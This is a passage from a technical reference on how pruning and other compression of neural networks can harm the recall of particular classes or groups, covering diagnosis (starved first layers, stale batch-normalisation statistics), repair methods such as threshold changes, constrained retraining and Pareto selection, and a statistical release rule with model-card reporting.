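Tran and colleagues tested the theory on UTKFace, a dataset of more than 20,000 face photographs. They trained ResNet-18 to classify ethnicity, removed increasing shares of its weights, smallest first, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. The groups were the classes, so each group's accuracy is its class recall.

The class "White", which makes up 42% of the photographs, had high recall and a small gradient before pruning. Its recall held steady under pruning and rose at the heaviest levels. "Others", with 7% of the photographs, started with much lower recall and a larger gradient, and its recall dropped sharply under pruning. Across the five classes, smaller classes tended to have larger gradients, and classes with greater curvature had lower accuracy and lay closer to the decision boundary. The larger network VGG-19 gave similar results for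 both ethnicity and sex.

The pattern could also arise if heavy pruning made the network predict "White" more often, which would raise recall for that class and lower it for the rest. The study does not report precision, so it cannot rule this out.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed group size directly by repeating one group's photographs up to 20 times while training ResNet-50, and measured the gradients at the end. Without repetition, the gradient for men was longer than the one for women, but it became shorter once the men's photographs appeared often enough. The same happened with three of the nine age groups. This is better evidence than a correlation because the photographs themselves stayed the same.

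But the experiment measured gradients, not recall after pruning, so it tests only the first half of the argument. The theory predicts equal gradients for two groups of equal size, and UTKFace has about as many men as women. Yet the gradients differed at the start, which suggests that training had stopped before reaching a true optimum.

Heavier pruning generally widens the accuracy gap between groups in the paper's results, but one set of results shows the opposite, even on the dataset that supplies the theory's main evidence. For a small network that classified ethnicity, the gap between the best and worst age groups fell from 17.9 points at 30% sparsity to 13.4 points at 90%, while overall accuracy rose from 54.6% to 55.9%.

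### What the bound cannot predict

An upper bound limits the added loss, but the true figure may be far lower or even negative. With two groups, the gradients point in opposite directions at the optimum, so any weight change that raises one group's loss through the slope lowers the other's. Group size determines how large the slope effect is for each group, but not which group it harms. With a 9-to-1 split, pruning might add 0.09 to the smaller group's loss and take 0.01 off the larger group's, or it might equally take 0.09 off the smaller group's loss and add 0.01 to the larger group's.

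The two changes would cancel in the overall loss, because 0.9 × 0.01 equals 0.1 × 0.09. Overall accuracy can hide a failing class through the same cancellation.

The result about group size also need not hold for more than two groups. Three groups with 50%, 30% and 20% of the examples could have losses with slopes of 3, −5 and 0 along a single weight. The weighted sum is zero, as an optimum requires, but the smallest group's gradient is also zero.

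With many groups, the equation still compares each group with all the others combined. By this reference's calculation, the gradient for "Others" in UTKFace should be about 13 times as long as the gradient for the other four classes combined. The gradient for "White" should also be about 1.4 times as long as the gradient for its other four classes combined, because "White" has less than half the examples. The short gradient measured for "White" is therefore an observation about this dataset and does not follow from the theorem.

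The bound may not track a class's recall for three more reasons. A Taylor expansion is accurate only for small changes, and removing 90% of the weights is a large one. Retraining then changes the remaining weights. And a group's training loss can rise without any predicted label changing, if the network assigns lower probability to correct answers but still ranks them first.

The theory's factors may not fully explain a class's loss, even where they matter. In the vision-transformer experiments described earlier, Zhang identified a "circuit" for each of 100 ImageNet classes. A circuit is a small set of internal units that reproduces the network's decisions about the class when every other unit is fixed at its average value. At 90% sparsity, classes with larger circuits tended to lose more accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.4. After controlling for six other factors, including gradient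 length, distance to the decision boundary and number of training images, the correlation was between 0.19 and 0.50 across five pruned models.

Zhang also pruned the network to 70% sparsity without retraining, put back the removed weights inside one class's circuit, and measured how much of the drop in that class's log-probability this undid. Summed over the classes, it undid 93% of the drop with Wanda and 81% with magnitude pruning. Putting the same number of weights back elsewhere undid at most 42%. Restoring the circuit for "American alligator" raised its recall from 48% to the original 92%.

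A class can depend on particular weights and can lose recall when a pruning rule removes them. The loss may be avoidable, because a different rule might have kept those weights.

### A detector that lost half its classes

The best-documented case where the recipe caused the loss is the convolutional attack detector from the previous section, which Biswas pruned in a preprint of September 2026. The dataset has 3.7 million records of network traffic from smart devices, each with 39 measurements. Biswas trained five copies of the detector from different seeds, removed the smallest 80% of the weights in every layer, and retrained each copy for eight passes through the data.

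| Average over five seeds | Original | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Average F1 over the classes | 0.542 | 0.271 |
| Classes materially damaged | – | 17 of 34 |

F1 combines the precision and recall of a class in one number, which is high only if both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

As before, a class counts as materially damaged if its recall drops by at least ten points and by more than 2σ in at least three of the five pairs of networks. σ is the standard deviation of the class's validation recall across the five original networks.

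False alarms should be rare under this rule. If pruning did nothing and the pruned networks varied no more than the originals, a class would pass the 2σ condition in three or more pairs about 0.4% of the time, by this reference's own calculation. Changing the ten-point threshold has a larger effect, but not enough to change the conclusion. A threshold of 5 points gives 22 damaged classes, and a threshold of 15 gives 14.

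The rule misses damage to classes that the original rarely recognised, since their recall was too low to fall by ten points. SQL injection and command injection, two attacks on websites, each lost about 5 points, so neither counts as damaged. They lost no more when heavier pruning of the first layer left the detector almost useless, so they had probably already lost all their recall.

A simpler test would have approved the pruned detector. If every attack label counts as "attack", the F1 for attacks against harmless traffic rose from 0.969 to 0.972. Meanwhile, the share of harmless records that the detector flagged as attacks rose from 32.1% to 82.1%. F1 could improve because very few of the records are harmless. The published rates imply about 55 in every 1,000, which gives these counts by this reference's own calculation:

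| Per 1,000 records | Original | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged as some attack | 904 | 937 |
| Attacks missed | 41 | 8 |
| Harmless records flagged | 18 | 45 |
| Harmless records passed | 37 | 10 |

The pruned detector makes 53 errors of this kind, compared with the original's 59, because it labels nearly everything an attack. The problem does show in balanced accuracy over the two categories, which falls from 81.8% to 58.5%.

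The 82.1% appears to come from a single network, since it matches the result for the first seed. Over all five seeds, the average rate of false alerts rose from 28.6% to 56.3% after pruning. Rates for individual pruned networks ranged from 5% to 99%, and two of the five had lower rates than the average original network. The pruned networks' average F1 also varied widely, from 0.009 to 0.405, but each one scored clearly lower than its original.

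### Tracing the fault to the first layer

Having too few weights left probably doesn't explain the damage to the detector. The perceptron in the previous section had even fewer, yet it had no damaged classes and its average F1 fell by only 0.013.

The pruned network had also kept most of the information about the collapsed classes. Biswas trained simple linear classifiers on the outputs of its last hidden layer, and they separated each collapsed class from the rest almost as well as they did in the original network. Retraining only the final layer raised average F1 from 0.271 to 0.526.

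The next possible cause was the first layer, where pruning had left only 38 of 192 weights. The layer has 64 filters of three weights each, and about 29 of them had lost all their connections to the input. Biswas left this layer unpruned, which kept 154 more weights, and removed 80% of the weights from the other layers. Average F1 was 0.529, and only two classes were damaged.

Using one weight-size threshold for the whole network, as Iofinova and colleagues did for their face classifiers, worked equally well. It damaged no class because it kept 71% of the first layer's weights while removing exactly 80% of the weights overall.

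If a starved first layer was the cause, damage should grow as that layer shrinks, even when the rest of the network stays the same. It should also appear in another kind of network whose input layer is starved in the same way. Biswas tested both, keeping the other layers at 80% sparsity:

| Weights left in the first layer | Damaged classes, convolutional network | Damaged classes, perceptron |
|---|---|---|
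| 1,997 | – | 0 |
| 998 | – | 0 |
| 192 | 2 | 4 |
| 154 | 1 | – |
| 96 | 4 | 13 |
| 38 | 17 | 18 |
| 19 | 25 | – |
| 10 | 25 | – |

The perceptron's collapse is strong evidence, because this network had withstood heavy pruning everywhere else.

A first layer does not necessarily need the 100 or so weights that the table might suggest. With 38 weights left, average F1 fell by 0.047 in a version with 32 filters, 0.271 with 64 and 0.318 with 128. Biswas had predicted similar losses and reports that the prediction failed. The versions differed in the share of filters still connected to the input, which was 87%, 54% and 29% respectively.

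Hand-built pruning patterns support this interpretation. When the 96 remaining weights were spread over all 64 filters, no class was damaged, but when they were packed into 32 filters, 12 classes were. If 80% of the layer's weights are removed roughly at random, a filter with three weights keeps at least one with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so about half the filters are disconnected regardless of how many there are.

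The last test concerns batch normalisation, a step that keeps a network's internal signals on a steady scale. For each channel of a layer's output it computes

normalised value = (value − stored mean) / stored standard deviation

and then rescales the result. The network estimates the stored numbers during training and uses them unchanged afterwards. In the pruned detectors, a few channels after the first layer had stored means that were wrong by up to 0.77 standard deviations.

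Biswas recomputed the statistics by running about 800,000 unlabelled training records through each finished detector, without changing any weights. Average F1 rose from 0.271 to 0.502, and the worst seed's F1 rose from 0.009 to 0.519. The number of damaged classes fell from 17 to one. Average false alerts fell from 56.3% to 33.3%, close to the original 28.6%. Correcting only the means produced the whole gain. In detectors with a protected first layer or a global threshold, the same procedure changed average F1 by only 0.001, as expected if their statistics were already sound.

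The causal explanation is still incomplete because the study did not track how retraining a starved network shifts the means. The repair also recovered less in other settings, undoing 44% to 65% of the loss in starved perceptrons and 38% in a convolutional detector trained on a second traffic dataset, TON_IoT.

### Outdated statistics in image classifiers

A related fault affects image networks pruned in one step without retraining. Removing weights makes each layer's output vary less, but batch normalisation still divides by the old, larger standard deviation. The shrinkage compounds from layer to layer. If each of 25 layers keeps 90% of the variance, only 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, remains after the last, and the network can barely distinguish between images.

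Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, call this signal collapse. In their experiments, a ResNet-20 at 90% sparsity assigned more than 99.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images to a single class. Its recall table would show one class near 100% and nine near zero. The whole network has failed, but an engineer reading the table might conclude that the nine classes are sensitive to pruning.

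Recomputing the statistics from 6,400 training images, again without changing any weights, restored much of the accuracy. The original ResNet-20 was 91.57% accurate. The last column was calculated for this report.

| Sparsity | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of the loss undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.79% | 86.65% | 62% |
| 80% | 54.01% | 78.50% | 65% |
| 90% | 11.79% | 49.16% | 47% |

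The effect was larger still for ResNeXt-101, a bigger network trained on ImageNet, whose accuracy at 80% sparsity rose from under 4.1% to 78.9%. More than half of ResNet-20's accuracy loss at 90% sparsity remained after the repair, so in that case Saikumar and Varghese go too far in calling signal collapse the root cause of accuracy loss in pruned networks. They also don't report per-class recall for the repaired networks, so the remaining loss could be spread evenly or fall on a few classes.

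The timing of the repair can matter. These image networks recovered when the statistics were recomputed right after pruning. In the attack detector, recomputing them helped only after retraining.

### Dividing the loss between recipe and class

When a better recipe removes part of a loss at about the same sparsity, simple subtraction gives the recipe's share:

recipe's share = (loss with the suspect recipe − loss with the better recipe) / loss with the suspect recipe

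For the attack detector, average F1 fell by 0.271 with the suspect recipe and by 0.013 with the protected one, so the recipe accounts for about 95% of the loss. On TON_IoT, the losses were 0.256 and 0.065, so it accounts for about 75%. This share varies with how much of the rest of the network can be pruned without lowering F1.

What is left over is not necessarily intrinsic, because a third recipe might remove some of it as well. The two classes still damaged with a protected first layer were a TCP flood from a single source and a UDP flood from many sources. Floods swamp a server with traffic, and the single-source and many-source versions look much alike. The published averages suggest that the pruned detectors mostly moved the line between the versions:

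| Type of flood | Change in recall, one source | Change in recall, many sources |
|---|---|---|
| TCP | −20.5 points | +18.0 points |
| UDP | +9.9 points | −16.5 points |

This fits Tran and colleagues' argument that examples near a decision boundary are the most exposed. But one or two damaged classes are weak evidence of sensitivity. Recomputing the statistics reduced the number of damaged classes from two to none with the first layer protected and raised it from none to one with the global threshold, while average F1 hardly changed in either case.

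The detector study is limited to one author's experiments on two traffic datasets. Its classes are not people, so nobody knows whether a starved first layer would harm one group of patients or applicants more than another. The study shows how to trace a failure, but overall accuracy fell by almost 16 points, so a careful engineer would have noticed this failure without checking per-class recall.

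It also does not explain the uneven losses that Hooker and colleagues found in image classifiers, because the first layers of those networks were much larger and probably not starved. Sensitivity remains a plausible explanation for those losses, as do the training schedule and the choice of pruning rule.

### Checks for an unexplained loss

The engineer starts with the checks that take the least effort and measures every class's recall again after each one, since a repair that helps one class can harm another.

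1. Look along the class's row in the confusion matrix to see which labels its lost examples now get. If examples from many classes end up in a single class, the network as a whole has probably failed. If they go to one similar class, pruning has probably moved the boundary between the two.

2. Recompute the batch-normalisation statistics on unlabelled training data, after the last round of training. Networks that use layer normalisation, as most transformers do, store no such statistics and can skip this check.

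3. Count the weights left in every layer and the share of first-layer filters that still have an input. In the attack detectors, losses were small when more than about 85% of filters were connected and large below about 65%. Biswas tested nothing in between, and other designs may have other limits.

4. Prune the original again to the same overall sparsity, once with the first layer protected and once with a single threshold for the whole network. Use several seeds for each. If results under the first recipe vary much more between seeds than results under the other two, that also points to a fault in the recipe.

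5. Give an unpruned copy the same extra training. If the class loses recall there too, the retraining is at fault and not the removal of weights.

6. If the loss survives all of this, check whether the class has few training examples, low recall in the original or many test examples whose top two scores are close. Each of these makes sensitivity more likely. Then prune in smaller steps to find the sparsity at which the loss begins, which is the most compression the class can take under the recipes tried so far.

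## Repairing the losses and deciding whether to release

If neither protecting the first layer nor recomputing the normalisation statistics restores a class's recall, the engineer has to accept a trade-off. The easiest remedies make the model somewhat slower or add a few false alarms. The most demanding require retraining under extra constraints or searching through many compressed models. Few of the studies behind these remedies report recall for each class, and some report gains that mostly vanish on new images, so a repaired model needs the same test as any other model before release.

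### Compressing less, or by another method

The simplest remedy is to keep more of the weights. Iofinova and colleagues measured how fast their face classifiers ran on an ordinary processor, which shows what this costs:

| Sparsity | Images per second |
|---|---|
| 0% (original) | 130 |
| 80% | 138 |
| 90% | 181 |
| 95% | 234 |
| 98% | 318 |
| 99.5% | 403 |

Lowering sparsity from 95% to 90% reduces the network's speed by about 23%. If a team has to lower it to 80%, the network is only 6% faster than the original. Releasing the original uncompressed may then be the better choice, provided it fits in memory.

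Another compression method may do less harm for a similar saving. In the largest Whisper speech recogniser, pruning half the weights more than doubled one gap between ethnic groups. Storing the weights in four bits significantly changed the error rate for only one accent group, speakers from England, by 0.73 points. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that choosing between these methods is a decision about fairness.

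Sometimes switching to a different saved copy of the network is enough to repair the losses. Engineers often save the network after every pass through the data and keep the most accurate copy. Hashemizadeh and colleagues compared that copy with the last one when predicting race from the UTKFace photographs, with groups defined by race and sex. At 90% sparsity, the most accurate copy scored 81.0% on the test set and the last copy 79.6%, but the largest excess accuracy gap was 6.9 points for the most accurate copy and 3.1 for the last. The result varied widely between seeds, and the pattern did not appear when the networks predicted gender. Still, comparing the saved copies by worst-class recall on validation data takes almost no computation.

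### Moving the decision threshold

A pruned network may lose recall on a rare class because it now predicts that class too rarely. Iofinova and colleagues call this threshold calibration bias, and measure it by dividing the number of times the network predicts the less common answer by the number of times that answer is true. A value of 1 means that the network predicts the answer as often as it is true, though not necessarily on the right images.

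Suppose 200 of 1,000 validation photographs show blond people. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the pruned network labels 160 photographs blond and is right about 136 of them. The ratio of blond labels to blond people is 0.80, recall is 68% and precision is 85%. The engineer then lowers the cut-off until the network labels 200 photographs blond. If half of the 40 new labels are right, recall rises to 78% and precision falls to 78%. The two are equal because the number of blond labels now matches the number of blond people.

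Iofinova and colleagues set one cut-off per attribute in this way, without using anyone's sex or age. Bias amplification fell at every sparsity and almost disappeared in networks with up to 90% of their weights removed. But bias amplification can fall while recall gets worse, and a single cut-off can help one group much more than another, so the engineer should still compare each group's recall before and after the change.

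Moving the cut-off works only if the network still scores true members of the class above other images. If it ranks them below many other images, a lower cut-off mostly adds false alarms. Iofinova and colleagues checked the ranking with the area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the cut-off. It was 80.5% for the original networks and 79.7% at 99.5% sparsity, so pruning had done little damage to the ranking. In a classifier with many classes, the equivalent of lowering the cut-off is adding a bonus to one class's score, which can ruin precision for a rare class.

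### Handing over uncertain cases

A team can also leave the hardest images to human reviewers. Companies sometimes ship a model with a list of fixed answers that override its predictions. Iofinova and colleagues noticed that when pruning changes the answer for an image, the original network was often unsure about that image. So they ranked the test images by the original network's uncertainty and replaced the sparse network's answers on the most uncertain ones with the correct labels, as a human reviewer might.

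In networks at 99.5% sparsity, replacing 5% of the answers with human ones cut average bias amplification by 23%, and replacing 10% cut it by 35%. If the bias had been spread evenly over the images, the cuts would have been about 5% and 10%. Using the original network's answers instead of human ones also reduced amplification substantially.

This takes human work, since 5% of the CelebA test set is about 1,000 photographs for each attribute. A fixed list also covers only images the team has already seen, and running the original network on every new image to find the uncertain ones would defeat the purpose of compression.

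A phone could use the compressed network's own uncertainty instead, and send doubtful images to a server or a person. The sparse networks' confidence was more accurate than the originals', differing from the share of correct answers by an average of 1.3 points at 99.5% sparsity, compared with 5.4 points before pruning. But about twice as many predictions were uncertain, so the phone would send more cases. It also would not send any case in which the network is confidently wrong. If compression has made the network label a rare disease "healthy" with high confidence, no reviewer will see those patients.

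### Taking weight decay out of the pruning score

Good and colleagues changed the rule that decides which weights to remove. Most training includes weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small by adding (ε / 2) × Σθ² to the loss, where θ stands for a weight and ε sets the strength of the penalty. Gradient pruning, a common alternative to magnitude pruning, estimates how much the loss would change without a given weight. It uses the score

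gradient pruning score = |θ × g|

where g is the slope of the loss as that weight increases, and it removes the weights with the lowest scores. But g includes the slope of the penalty, which has nothing to do with how well the network classifies images. Undecayed Pruning subtracts it:

Undecayed Pruning score = |ε × θ² − θ × g|

Take two weights of 0.5, with ε = 0.01. The penalty's slope is ε × θ, or 0.005, for both.

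| Weight | Slope of the whole loss | Slope without the penalty | Gradient pruning score | Undecayed Pruning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.005 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | −0.005 | 0 | 0.0025 |

Gradient pruning would remove Q first, even though Q helps the network classify. Q's slope is zero only because the penalty cancels that benefit. Undecayed Pruning would remove P, and magnitude pruning would score the two equally. If training has fully converged, g is zero for every weight, so Undecayed Pruning ranks the weights exactly as magnitude pruning does.

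On CIFAR-10 with five sizes of ResNet, Undecayed Pruning gave a lower slope α than magnitude pruning, most clearly in larger networks and at higher sparsity. Magnitude pruning was slightly more accurate in only three of 20 comparisons. Good and colleagues call the gain "only a minor improvement", and α gives little information about any single class. The method needs only a gradient calculation before pruning, so it is easy to try, but it is unlikely to restore a class whose recall has collapsed.

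### Retraining with equal group losses

Tran and colleagues attribute unequal harm to differences between groups in gradient length and curvature. They propose retraining the pruned network while making both equal across groups. They recommend a shortcut that requires only that each group's average training loss equal the loss over the whole dataset. Calculating gradient length and curvature at every training step takes more than ten times as long.

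The shortcut can reduce accuracy. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it gave lower recall than the full method on all ten digits. Its lowest recall for any digit was 71.3%, compared with 78.4% for the full method, and its overall accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 85.7%. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the two methods differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The clearest figures on retraining after pruning come from a small network that predicts ethnicity from UTKFace photographs. The gap here is the network's highest accuracy on any age group minus its lowest.

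| Sparsity | Gap, ordinary | Gap, equal losses | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, equal losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.9 points | 17.2 points | 54.6% | 53.8% |
| 50% | 18.6 points | 16.1 points | 54.5% | 53.2% |
| 70% | 15.2 points | 16.3 points | 52.9% | 49.7% |
| 90% | 13.4 points | 5.0 points | 55.9% | 47.2% |

At 70% sparsity, retraining widened the gap and lowered accuracy. At 90%, it cut the gap by more than half but lowered accuracy by almost nine points. Much of the narrowing must be levelling down, where the gap shrinks because the best group does worse. Overall accuracy always lies between the best and worst groups' accuracy so, by this reference's own calculation, the best age group scored at least 55.9% before retraining and at most 52.2% after it. The worst group gained at most 4.7 points and may have gained nothing.

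Tran and colleagues report better results for larger networks, where equalising the losses narrowed the gaps and kept accuracy close to that of ordinary pruning. Equalising the losses after pruning often worked better than doing so only in the original network, especially at high sparsity. This is useful for a team that downloads a large trained model and may be unable to retrain it before pruning.

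### Limiting the excess accuracy gap during training

Equalizing losses across groups does not account for how well the original network performed on each one. Hashemizadeh and colleagues instead use a four-step method to limit the harm that pruning adds.

1. The engineer sets a tolerance, such as two points. No group may lose more than two points beyond the loss over the whole dataset. The rule puts no limit on groups that do better than average.

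2. Each group gets a multiplier, λ, which starts at zero and sets how much extra attention training pays to that group. After every batch of images the software updates it:

   new λ = the larger of 0 and [old λ + step size × (excess accuracy gap − tolerance)]

   If the gap is five points and the tolerance two, λ grows. Once the gap falls below two points, λ shrinks again.

3. The software needs a stand-in for accuracy when it adjusts the weights. Accuracy changes in jumps, as single images flip from wrong to right, so it has no useful slope for training to follow. The stand-in replaces each loss of accuracy with the rise in training loss. The multipliers continue to respond to the real accuracy.

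4. The software remembers each group's 40 most recent right or wrong answers. A batch of 128 images contains only one or two from each of 100 classes, far too few to estimate accuracy. The memory makes the estimate steadier, at the price of including some answers from an earlier state of the network.

The multiplier amounts to a change in how much each group counts. The original network's losses are fixed, so for a single group with a non-zero multiplier, training minimises

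(1 − λ) × (loss over the whole dataset) + λ × (group's loss)

If the group supplies 10% of the examples and λ is 0.3, its share of the total is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3, or 37%, so the network trains as though the group's share of the examples were nearly four times as large.

The extra bookkeeping added about 2% to training time on CIFAR-100. The table compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning. The groups are races in the face dataset FairFace, combinations of race and sex in UTKFace, and the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. All gaps are in points.

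| Dataset and sparsity | Images | Largest excess gap, ordinary | Largest excess gap, constrained | Pairwise maximum, ordinary | Pairwise maximum, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, 99% | Training | 2.3 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| | Test | 2.1 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| UTKFace, 90% | Training | 10.0 | 1.0 | 11.5 | 2.4 |
| | Test | 3.1 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 6.0 |
| UTKFace, 92.5% | Training | 30.7 | 2.3 | 34.2 | 3.8 |
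| | Test | 3.6 | 3.3 | 8.8 | 10.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 92.5% | Training | 3.0 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| | Test | 14.3 | 13.8 | 26.2 | 25.0 |

The method met its tolerance on the training images in all four cases, and its test accuracy stayed within a point of ordinary fine-tuning. On the test images, the gaps shrank noticeably only for UTKFace at 90% sparsity. Hashemizadeh and colleagues conclude that no method they tried, including their own, reliably reduced the disparity on unseen data. On the CIFAR-100 test images, equal losses combined with the same memory did slightly better than their method, with a maximum pairwise gap of 24.2 points. The CIFAR-100 test gaps are close to the 22 points that chance alone would produce with 100 test images per class and a flip rate of 20%.

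Memorisation probably explains much of the failure. After ordinary fine-tuning, the pruned CIFAR-100 network labelled 99.8% of its training images correctly, but only 64.9% of the test images. A rule about training accuracy has little effect when the network makes almost no training errors. Updating the multipliers from held-out images would address this, though rare classes have few images to spare.

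An earlier method, FairGRAPE, estimates how much each weight matters to each group before it prunes. In its published result on FairFace, the largest excess gap was 10.7 points, far worse than ordinary fine-tuning in the comparison above. When Hashemizadeh and colleagues ran its code on UTKFace, it took more than 90 hours on a powerful graphics processor. FairGRAPE's developers had left the group "Others" out of UTKFace because they considered it ambiguous. Pruning usually harms that group most, and without it even ordinary fine-tuning produces little disparity. Anyone comparing repair methods should check that the hardest group is still in the data.

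### Weighing groups during compression

FairLRF, the low-rank method of Guo and colleagues, needs no retraining. After factorizing one layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, it sets some entries of the resulting smaller tables to zero. It chooses these with the score

score = ½ × θ² × (h₁ − β × h₂)

where θ is an entry and h₁ and h₂ measure how sharply the loss curves for the worse-served and better-served groups. The method removes entries from the rows and columns with the lowest total scores. A larger β makes it more willing to harm the better-served group. With β at zero, the score would protect the worse-served group without rewarding harm to anyone.

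On the skin-disease photographs, factorization without the group scores lowered the equal-opportunity gap from 0.281 to 0.264, so about a quarter of FairLRF's improvement came from factorization alone. The equalized-odds score adds no separate evidence, because it is almost exactly half the equal-opportunity score for every method compared. In the CelebA smile-recognition task, the equal-opportunity gap fell only from 0.034 to 0.031, and precision for men, the worse-served group, fell from 89.6% to 89.4%.

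FairLRF made the whole model about 1.57 times smaller by compressing a single layer. The main difficulty is finding good settings. The best β differed between the two datasets, and on CelebA Guo and colleagues tried 361 combinations of two other settings. Trying more combinations raises the chance of picking a model that looks fair on the validation data only by luck.

FairCompressAgent, from Guo and Shi, automates such a search with a language model, which receives each result before making its next choice. Only ten of the 40 combinations of pruning, quantization and factorization met the limits on average precision and the equal-opportunity gap. Neither pruning nor quantization alone met them, but pruning followed by quantization sometimes did. Adding quantization to the best factorized model made it fail.

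Guo and Shi chose three compressed models before looking at the test set. On the test images, the smallest had a slightly higher average precision than the original (53.6% vs. 52.8%) and a slightly smaller equal-opportunity gap (0.256 vs. 0.265).

When the user asked for a gap of at most 0.20, none of the 40 models qualified. The system reported that the request had failed and named the closest model. It would relax a limit only if the user told it to, which is a good practice for human teams too.

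Zhang's experiments on pruned language models show why each candidate needs its own measurements. A score calculated without testing the finished models predicted a 16.1% improvement for the worst-served kind of text. The models selected with it were 6.0% to 7.7% worse than two simpler alternatives, even though the score gave consistent results on different halves of the data. Models chosen by measuring the finished candidates were 2.7% to 8.0% better than the reference models.

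### Choosing among the candidates

After several repairs, a team may have a dozen models that differ in size and fairness. Paganini narrows the choice using Pareto optimality, a concept from economics. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other candidate is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The team can discard the models that aren't Pareto-optimal without first agreeing on how to weigh fairness against size.

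Take six made-up candidates, all required to reach 98% accuracy:

| Candidate | Accuracy | Sparsity | Max-min gap in recall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% | 50% | 2.0 points | Pareto-optimal |
| 2 | 98.5% | 60% | 3.0 points | Candidate 3 is sparser and fairer |
| 3 | 98.4% | 70% | 2.2 points | Pareto-optimal |
| 4 | 98.1% | 75% | 5.0 points | Candidate 5 is sparser and fairer |
| 5 | 98.2% | 80% | 4.5 points | Pareto-optimal |
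| 6 | 97.6% | 90% | 7.0 points | Too inaccurate |

The choice among candidates 1, 3 and 5 depends on how much extra sparsity a team needs to justify a larger gap. Candidate 5 has ten points more sparsity than candidate 3, but its gap is 2.3 points larger. A team should prefer candidate 5 if about 4.3 points of sparsity are enough to justify each extra point of gap, and keep candidate 3 if it needs more. Candidate 1 is the best choice only if a point of gap is worth at least 100 points of sparsity.

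Paganini applied this to AlexNet, an older image network, trained on handwritten digits and pruned with several structured methods. The Pareto-optimal models came from different pruning methods, so no single method was best for every balance of size and fairness. Someone who valued fairness 100 times as much as sparsity would have chosen a model at about 68% sparsity. Paganini points out that the people a model classifies may weigh fairness and sparsity very differently from the people who design it, and asks teams to state how they chose.

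The approach needs two changes for practical use. Paganini applied the 98% requirement to test results, but a team should compare candidates on validation data so that the test set remains an independent check. It should also plot model size against worst-class recall rather than the max-min gap, because the gap shrinks when the best class gets worse and chance inflates it. Noise will still make the lowest of many recalls look worse than it is. Even a Pareto-optimal model may be unacceptable, since every candidate could be unfair.

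### A release rule

The final decision needs a minimum recall for every class and a limit on how many points of recall any class may lose relative to the original model. The minimum depends on the intended use and applies whether training or compression caused the errors. The loss limit catches a class whose recall falls from 98% to 85% but stays above the minimum. This limit should apply to the raw drop in recall, not to the excess accuracy gap.

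The team should fix both numbers before it sees any test results. It should also decide who has to prove what. A safe rule passes a class only if the data make a breach unlikely, so that a shortage of evidence counts against release. For the loss, the upper end of a 90% interval has to lie below the limit. With n test examples, of which b are newly wrong and c newly right, that interval is approximately

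(b − c) / n ± 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

For the floor, the lower end of a 90% Wilson interval for the compressed model's recall has to lie above it. Suppose the floor is 70% and the loss limit is five points:

| Class | Test examples | Recall, original | Recall, compressed | Newly wrong / newly right | Interval for recall | Interval for loss (points) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
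| A | 500 | 92.0% | 91.0% | 20 / 15 | 88.7% to 92.9% | −0.9 to 2.9 | Pass |
| B | 400 | 87.5% | 77.5% | 46 / 6 | 73.9% to 80.7% | 7.2 to 12.8 | Fail: loss |
| C | 60 | 80.0% | 78.3% | 3 / 2 | 68.5% to 85.8% | −4.5 to 7.8 | Undecided |
| D | 500 | 66.0% | 65.0% | 18 / 13 | 61.4% to 68.4% | −0.8 to 2.8 | Fail: floor |

The team cannot release this model, and each class that does not pass needs a different response. Less compression might let class B pass. Class C needs more test images because the current ones are too few to show whether its loss is really small. Class D's recall was below the floor before compression, so only a better original model or a narrower use will help.

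Because every class has to pass, a model that actually breaches a limit has only about a 5% chance of passing, however many classes there are. But a sound model may also fail. With 20 independent classes, each with an 80% chance of passing, a model that had lost nothing would pass on all of them only about 1% of the time. To raise that to 80%, a team would need about 620 test examples per class instead of 248, assuming a loss limit of five points and a flip rate of 10%. These figures are this reference's own calculations. A team with hundreds of classes will have to combine related ones, or choose in advance a smaller set in which errors do serious harm.

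The final check needs data that was not used to train the model, set cut-offs or choose among candidates. The check should cover the complete system, including new cut-offs and any cases the device sends to a person. If the model fails and the team repairs it, the next attempt needs new test images, because a team that keeps retrying on the same images could eventually pass by luck.

### What to report

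Paganini recommends model cards, documents that accompany a released model and describe its performance and intended uses. For a compressed classifier, the card should let a reader check the release decision without having to trust the team's summary. Medical devices, hiring tools and other regulated products may need further documents, and the team should look these up in the official rules of each country where it will release the model. The card itself should give:

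- the intended use, and uses for which the team has not tested the model
- the original model, the compression method, the sparsity or number of bits in each layer, and any retraining
- the number of training seeds, and the rule for choosing which saved copy to release
- the source of the test data, the way the team obtained labels for classes and groups, and anyone the data leave out
- for every class and group, the number of test examples, recall and precision before and after compression, the counts of newly wrong and newly right answers, and the intervals
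- the floor, the loss limit, the reasons for both and the date on which the team fixed them
- every class that failed or had too few examples, listed by name
- the repairs the team tried, the number of candidates it compared, and how it weighed size against fairness
- any changed cut-offs, and the share of cases that go to a person or a larger model
- how many times the team used the final test data
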